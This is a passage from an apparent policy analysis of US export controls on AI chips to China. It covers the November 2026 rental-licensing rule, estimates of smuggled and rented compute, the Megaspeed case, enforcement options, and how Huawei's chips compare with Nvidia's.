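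The bureau will review applications case by case, which has an odd result for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. An application to sell them to a company in China faces a presumption of denial, but on paper, an application to supply them to a Malaysian data centre that rents them to the same company does not. The bureau's decisions on actual applications will matter more than the rule's wording.

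The rules also exempt commercial recommender systems, which choose products in online shops and posts on social media. The bureau considers these less dangerous. But the chips that train a recommender can also train a language model. An operator who relies on the exemption therefore has to know what a customer is running as well as who the customer is, and Koonin thinks outsiders can't tell the two uses apart.

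### Existing customers and linked data centres

Some data centres were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. They must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Under the rule's wording, applying by then is not enough, so an operator that applied on time could still be penalised if the decision is slow. The penalty is mainly the loss of future chips, which is a serious threat to an operator that wants to expand, but much less of one to an operator that already has all the chips it needs and is willing to give up American suppliers.

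Morrison Foerster also call some of the bureau's claims about older data-centre deals significant but contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have an obvious argument that their rentals were legal at the time.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster among several buildings, because the rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centres. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the bureau might treat the sites as one, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

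A Chinese company could, however, rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, staying below the threshold at every one while using 7,500 chips in total. If it then trained a single model across all ten sites, the bureau could perhaps argue that the training linked the operators. But each operator might know only about its own 750 chips, and the licence requirement depends on what the operator knows. Training over ordinary networks also wastes some computing power, so ten sites would be less than ten times as fast as one.

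### What 12 million TPP can do

Aggregate TPP is the TPP of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. For the H100,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The chip figure matches the H100's 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, since 989 × 16 is about 15,800. Reaching the threshold would take about 570 chips rated at 21,000, the ceiling for case-by-case sales to China, so the number of chips needed falls as chips improve.

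To find how fast such a cluster trains, divide the aggregate TPP by 16. This gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second at peak. Training never reaches the peak. If the chips average 40% of it, they deliver 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 386 days

or a little over a year. The table gives the time for runs of other sizes, and for training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' peak speed.

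| Size of run | 16-bit, 40% of peak | 8-bit, 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues' limit) | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 386 days | 193 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 53 years | 26 years |

These figures assume that every chip works on the same run without a break. They also assume a somewhat high speed, since Denain and Wu expect only 15 to 35% of peak speed in the main phase of training. In 16-bit arithmetic, the 10^25 run would take 441 days at 35% and almost three years at 15%. But few developers now train entirely in 16-bit arithmetic, so the real time for a skilled team might well fall between the two columns.

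A company that stays below the threshold at one site therefore can't do a frontier training run, but it can still do useful work. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, which implies about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same training would take about five months on 760 H800s. A company could also use 760 H200s to run 47 copies of Kimi K3, at 16 chips each.

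This is partly because the threshold limits capacity, not total use. A customer may keep 750 H100s busy for one month or three years. A data centre can easily check capacity because it knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer. A limit on total FLOP would fit the danger better, but the operator would have to add up the customer's work over time and possibly across other companies' data centres.

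The bureau's threshold is close to the 1,000 high-end chips at which Trager and colleagues would require a data centre to have a licence, and almost 50 times the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. It looks reasonable for slowing large commercial developers, but far too high for enforcing a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

### Five more countries

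The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The bureau considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which controlled chips reach a user or place that the rules forbid. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

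Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. So Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. Microsoft would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. A reasonable argument for the difference is that the United States can punish American parent companies more easily, though Malaysia may see the exemption as protection for American cloud companies.

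The bureau also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. It will watch for them and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse position in the American export-control system. It could also put individual foreign companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers to whom exporters need special permission to sell. This is close to what Trager and colleagues want, since a country would be penalised for failing to police its own companies. But they want a certification body to judge every country by published standards, whereas here the American government decides alone and offers no certificate to countries that want to comply.

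### Foundries and model weights

A Chinese chip designer might also order AI chips from a foreign factory under a false description. Since January 2025, chip factories and chip-packaging firms have had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves designers with fewer ways to overcome that presumption if they are in countries that need a licence for AI chips. TSMC falls under the rule because it uses American technology.

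The same rule loosened control over finished models. It formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including export category 4E091, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The category never applied to open-weight models. The bureau says it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal changed little in practice. But it leaves the American chip rules much stricter than the rules for weights, although weights are far easier to move. A foreign company that cannot get enough chips to train a frontier model might still run one if an American developer agreed to send it the weights. General controls on weapons-related uses and sanctioned buyers still apply, but they were not written for such transfers.

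### Bills in Congress

Almost all of these rules come from the executive branch, which can also relax them, as it did in the H200 decision. Congress may now write some of them into law. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Such sales already need a licence that the bureau would normally refuse, so the bill would mainly stop the president from allowing Blackwell sales as he did H200 sales. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least mid-2028.

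The MATCH Act aims to hold allied makers of chipmaking equipment, above all Dutch and Japanese ones, to the same restrictions as their American competitors. This addresses the weakness in the foreign direct product rule but risks a quarrel with the governments whose help the United States needs most. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. That could help the bureau find smuggled chips, but it would not show who is using a chip over a network.

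Faisal reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed. Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the bill would tighten China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it the same week. As of 8 December, none of the three measures was law, and the defence bill still needed the votes of both chambers and the president's signature. Its chances are good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

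## How many restricted chips get through?

Chinese developers have obtained a great many restricted chips despite American controls. Smugglers bring some into China. Others go to front companies that appear to belong to a permitted country but act for a Chinese owner or customer. Chinese developers also rent chips in foreign data centres, a practice American rules mostly allowed until November 2026.

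These flows overlap, so adding them together would count some chips more than once. A front company in Singapore could buy a chip, rent it to a Chinese developer for a year and then ship it to Shenzhen, and that one chip would appear in all three counts. Governments also have more control over some flows than others, because a data centre can end a rental but nobody can recall a smuggled chip.

The most useful comparison is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which a newsletter on Chinese technology published in spring 2026. Its estimates, in H100-equivalents, are:

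| Source of China's compute | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The table has no row for front companies because the chips they buy end up either smuggled or rented. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so smuggled chips were a little over 2% of the total and rented ones about 5%. By these medians, China had smuggled in about as much compute as it had legally imported.

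A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This gives some support to the total, but not to the split between smuggling and renting.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. Most of the smuggled compute arrived in 2025, when the United States had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and smugglers had moved to the much faster Blackwell generation.

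Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the smuggling chain. At the export end, it added up public allegations from indictments and press investigations and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about 141,000, and press reports suggest about 111,000 are missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

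Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts the allegations and then scales them up for smuggling that nobody noticed. A simplified version of the calculation takes the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two big cases, which leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. A further 20% discount for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. The total then depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light:

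| Share detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation at this end has a median of 530,000 and almost the same range. The central assumption of 25% detection is little more than an educated guess, because it draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The simplified total also depends heavily on Megaspeed. At 25% detection, it is about 430,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing and about 780,000 if all its missing chips went to China.

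To estimate smuggling from the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells, then allowed for buyers who arrange their own imports. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, many of them handling dozens or hundreds of chips at a time. This method gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI's final estimate combines this result with its other estimate.

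Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. It also estimated that smuggling supplied 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

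Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the gap may not reflect smuggling, because customs offices can classify the same goods differently. But the gap covers only one route, and it makes the lowest estimates of smuggling hard to believe.

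Documents that name individual chips give far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. They are useful mainly for identifying the buyers, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

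Even the median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is in principle enough compute to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under a month. But many of these chips are probably scattered among buyers who acquired them in small lots, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not repair a large smuggled cluster.

### Front companies and rented chips

There is no good estimate of how many chips front companies have bought. Under the headquarters test, a front company's purchase can break American rules even if the chips never enter China, so investigators have to establish who controls a company as well as where its chips are. If Megaspeed is a Chinese front, all the restricted chips it bought without a licence after the test took effect would count as failures of the controls, including those still in Malaysia.

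ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up the likely size of known projects, above all a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, then allows for other data centres and undiscovered rentals. The estimate is very uncertain because of these allowances and because all four major American cloud companies declined to say how much of their computing serves Chinese customers. It also predates the November 2026 licence requirement, which should reduce rentals if operators comply.

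The delay in sending data between countries doesn't seem to prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts they can because of this delay, but a reader of the article disagreed. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside one building, and the developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and collect results. A more serious obstacle is that rented capacity is divided among many operators.

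Changes in American policy could matter more than any of these leaks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the January rule on H200 sales could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so exports on that scale would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

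### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023, according to business filings described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Swiftdata, the Singapore company that now owns Megaspeed, was incorporated in October 2023, the month the United States announced its headquarters test.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites *New York Times* reporting that ownership of Megaspeed passed in November from a holding company belonging to its head, Alice Huang, to the new Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The timing suggests an attempt to get around the new rule, but it does not prove who controlled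 Megaspeed afterwards.

Megaspeed's assets then rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to its filings. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* puts its purchases since 2023 at $4.6–4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, including more than 136,000 chips. According to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves roughly 50,000 unexplained, though some could have been in storage or in transit.

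Much of the demand came from Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes records, obtained by Reuters, of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They list US$13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, including a $2.12 billion deposit from Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, for 615 computing systems. The records do not identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. They are consistent with a large rental business, which could have been legal at the time.

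In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments call its chief executive. According to media reports, she left her post as managing director in late 2023, while Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

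After Nvidia's decision, Megaspeed reportedly continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. One possible supplier is Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023. American rules did not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States, so Aivres could buy them without a licence.

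The case became a public scandal after the *New York Times* reported on 29 October 2026 that American intelligence sources suspected Alice Huang of spying for China and steering chips there. The paper also reported that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. The *Financial Times* then described a network of companies that allegedly moved chips through South-East Asia. *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how many chips had reached China or how. China calls the spying allegations a smear, and Reuters could not verify them.

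On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual case of it. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex.

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This leaves open whether Nvidia should have known. Under questioning, he conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He did not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

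Filings and official statements establish Megaspeed's new parent company, its rapid growth, the inspection and the blacklisting. The figure of 50,000 missing chips comes from the press. As of early December, the allegations that Megaspeed was a Chinese front and sent chips to China remained unproven, and the company says it complied with the law.

### What the prosecutions cover

The joint statement counts 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Dennis (2026), in *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China*, summarises four of the cases from Justice Department documents:

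| Case | Hardware | Value | Outcome or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | $3.9 million in payments | Charges, November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | H100s and H200s, of which about 1,800 are thought to have reached China | $160 million, including attempted exports | Plea deal |
| Supermicro employees | Servers with B200s and H200s | $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary, $510 million of it sent on to China | Three people charged, March 2026 |
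| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers | $300 million | Charges, October 2026 |

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes another case from March 2026, involving a scheme worth $170 million.

Dennis totals the four cases in the table at about $974 million, counting only the $510 million for Supermicro. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost nearly $12 billion at the Supermicro price, so the named cases would be about 8% of the total. This comparison is rough because the values measure different things and include some chips that agents stopped.

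Prosecutions are a poor measure of smuggling because they depend on what investigators look for and can prove. If the government doubled its investigators, cases could rise while smuggling fell. Indictments also come late. The Bureau of Industry and Security had stopped Supermicro shipments to the intermediary long before prosecutors made the allegations public. And some smuggling chains may involve nobody the United States can arrest, particularly since selling restricted chips is legal inside China.

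An indictment can reveal a great deal about one network, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can examine years of earlier sales. This is partly why Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illegal trades. But those sales reveal little about networks that nobody has caught.

### Who checks the buyers?

The bureau is small for the trade it polices. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to cover all controlled exports. Apex's deposit for Megaspeed's computing systems was 11 times as large. As recently as 2024, the bureau had only one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. It has since collected much larger fines, but a few big settlements can raise that total even if inspections in Malaysia don't increase.

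The November rules will give the bureau a lot more work, because it will have to judge licence applications for five more countries and review large rentals to Chinese companies. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the bureau gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice, and questions whether the government can show that the new approach helps it track chips better. Without some measure of leakage, Congress will struggle to judge whether the controls deserve more money.

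In practice, the government relies on sellers to check their customers. This makes some sense because Nvidia knows far more about its buyers than the bureau does. But the seller also profits from the sale, and its checks may serve other purposes. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia inspected the site to make sure the customer had installed the equipment properly.

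Nvidia has now created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, along with a board committee on export controls. Huang argues that no company can stop smuggling alone. He is probably right, because Nvidia cannot force a buyer's customers to disclose their records. But that is a less convincing explanation for why Nvidia approved Megaspeed, a new cloud company with no customers and very little cash.

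### What would have changed the outcome?

The remedies now in force or under discussion would have affected different parts of the Megaspeed case:

| Remedy | Likely effect | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips sent to Singapore and Malaysia | Officials could have questioned Megaspeed's ownership and funding before it bought billions of dollars of chips | A convincing false application |
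| Licences for large rentals to Chinese companies | Megaspeed's deals to supply Alibaba would have needed approval | Chips physically taken to China |
| Blacklisting in June 2025 | Other American suppliers would have had to stop 17 months earlier | Chips delivered before then |
| Licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in the United States | Aivres would have needed permission to buy the chips | Other suppliers |
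| Chips that report their location | Investigators could have learned whether the missing chips were still in Malaysia | Who owned or rented them |

Requiring a license before the sale would probably have made the most difference. Megaspeed's finances and recent change of owner were obvious reasons to ask questions, and refusing a license would have prevented the problem, so investigators wouldn't have had to find the chips afterwards. Earlier blacklisting looks like the easiest improvement. The government was suspicious enough to inspect Megaspeed in June 2025 but didn't warn every seller until November 2026. It may have wanted to protect the criminal investigation, but the delay gave other suppliers more time to sell.

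The rental rule would also have applied to another Apex order, a $1.52 billion purchase of 440 Blackwell systems. If each system was a rack of 72 chips, as the price suggests, the order covered nearly 32,000 chips, about 100 times the new licensing threshold. The government could still have approved the order, but officials would have known about it.

Location verification is useful for the narrower problem of confirming that a chip is near a particular place. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than about 500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could distinguish a chip in nearby Johor from one in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, whose reply would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre.

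A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply at all, though 50,000 chips that didn't reply would give investigators a good reason to visit. Nvidia says it has deployed technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check.

### What an audit could count

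Inspectors auditing a company's data centres would start with the serial numbers in the seller's delivery records, check which of those chips were on the premises and ask the company to account for the rest. They would also need to test the machines, because prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants used dummy equipment to pass audits.

Unlike prosecutions, a random sample could provide an estimate of how many chips are missing across a whole region. Suppose auditors chose 1,000 serial numbers at random from a million chips delivered to South-East Asia and could not find 60 of them. That would suggest that about 6% of the million, or 60,000 chips, were missing, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The real margin would be larger because chips go to buyers in big batches, so the auditors would need to visit many companies. They would also have to rule out chips that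 had failed or that the buyer had legally resold.

A physical count would not detect a front company that kept all its chips in place, or a legitimate operator that rented them to a forbidden customer. To detect these cases, auditors would need ownership records and customer accounts. ChinaTalk recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, partly because nobody outside these companies can currently measure rentals by Chinese customers well.

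Host governments would have to cooperate too. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although its officers took part in the June 2025 inspection. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said chips had passed through Singapore to other countries, where his government could not investigate everything.

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count arranged by the company under investigation will persuade few people unless the government can compare it with Nvidia's delivery records. Under the new licensing rules, Washington could require other operators to complete an independent count before their next shipment.

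## Have chip controls slowed AI development in China?

The effect of chip controls on China's AI development is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if Chinese companies could have bought any chip they wanted since October 2022. The available comparisons are poor substitutes. Comparing China before and after the controls mixes their effect with that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which raised demand for AI chips everywhere. Comparing China with the United States doesn't isolate the controls either, because American developers have more money as well as more chips. Chinese policy also changed. By the time Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips instead, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

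If the controls slowed Chinese AI, they must have reduced the compute that Chinese developers could get, Chinese chipmakers must have failed to replace it, and the shortage must have made Chinese models weaker or delayed them. There is strong evidence that China is short of compute, but much weaker evidence that the shortage has held back its best models.

### China's share of the world's compute

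Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Other estimates of China's share range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which puts Chinese companies' holdings at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That was less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned, and the share had fallen over time. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from the same database by counting electricity instead of operations, because the chips in China do less work per watt. The highest figure follows from ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes smuggled and rented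 chips and comes to about 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

China would have to expand very quickly to keep its share of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Huawei, the largest Chinese AI chipmaker, should produce about 1.9 times as many chips in 2026 as in 2025. Chinese companies may have made up some of the difference by renting chips abroad, but American rules now restrict that too.

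The gap is also large at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 17 million H100-days, so it would take around seven months at Horinger and about two weeks at Colossus 2. This comparison favours Horinger because it assumes that Huawei's chips spend as much of their time doing useful work as Nvidia's. A seven-month training run is still feasible.

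The controls can't account for the whole gap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their US rivals even without the controls. But they would have bought more than they did, since Chinese buyers have turned to smugglers for hundreds of thousands of chips that they could otherwise have ordered from Nvidia.

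CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if China imported three million H200s in 2026, its own factories could not match that amount of computing power before 2028 or 2029. That amount is an upper limit on the compute the controls could be holding back, since Beijing might not let its companies buy that many chips.

### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

Chinese chipmakers have taken much of Nvidia's market. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports figures from the market researcher IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, and three other Chinese makers had between 3% and 5% each. Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls.

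These figures imply that Nvidia's half-yearly shipments fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei replaced at most about half of the missing units. How much computing power it replaced is less clear. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it had counted, or whether they included the restricted B200 and B300. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia has "dropped to zero" in China, which conflicts with IDC's 34% unless he and IDC are counting different sales.

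Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, at about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates.

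American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment explain part of this weakness. SMIC, the Chinese factory that makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest generation. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer. A smaller die is less likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei gave the Ascend 950 two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in its predecessor. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

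SMIC could make far more Ascend processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that 20,000 wafers would be enough for millions of Ascend dies, and conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The tightest limit for now is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls on them took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year. Only about 240,000 would use high-bandwidth memory made in China, 750,000 would use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 or so would depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around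 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China supplied to Huawei in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%.

Software is a further obstacle. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs and poorly documented. This affects training most, because one run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

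Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the better version of the Ascend 950 may match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar. This helps explain the finding in Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Chinese companies can use domestic chips to serve customers and save scarce Nvidia chips for training.

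That division may not last. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese chips can already handle large training runs, though perhaps at a high cost.

### Have the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

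Huang has long argued that the controls hand Nvidia's Chinese business to Huawei. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen, as he warned, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in early 2026. But Chinese suppliers' larger share of a restricted market does not mean that China has more computing power than it would have had with Nvidia's chips.

American policy both helps and hinders Chinese chipmaking. Blocking Nvidia's sales gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought better chips, and their money funds its chip development. But restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory limit what Huawei can make. So far the limits on production seem to have the stronger effect, because Huawei has more willing customers than it can supply. Much of its recent growth also came from foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor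 dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huang's argument is stronger over the longer term. Developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in the software and help Huawei fix them, which makes the next generation more attractive. Nvidia benefited from the same process for years. Epoch AI thinks this could improve the real performance of Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, but considers the process to be at an early stage, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

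Epoch AI roughly estimates that, even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. That would be a poor result for a country trying to overtake the United States, but it would still be a serious problem for a bloc trying to prevent dangerous training, because 12 million H100-equivalents a year is enough for many frontier training runs and the bloc would control none of the chips.

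It is hard to know how much of this industry China would have built without the controls, because the government wanted domestic chips long before 2022. The controls probably forced Chinese AI companies to use domestic chips sooner, and Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 suggests that relaxing the controls won't simply reverse the change.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most of the best Chinese models have open weights, so researchers often use the gap between open-weight and closed models as a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. To measure it, they count the days since a closed model first reached the open model's score.

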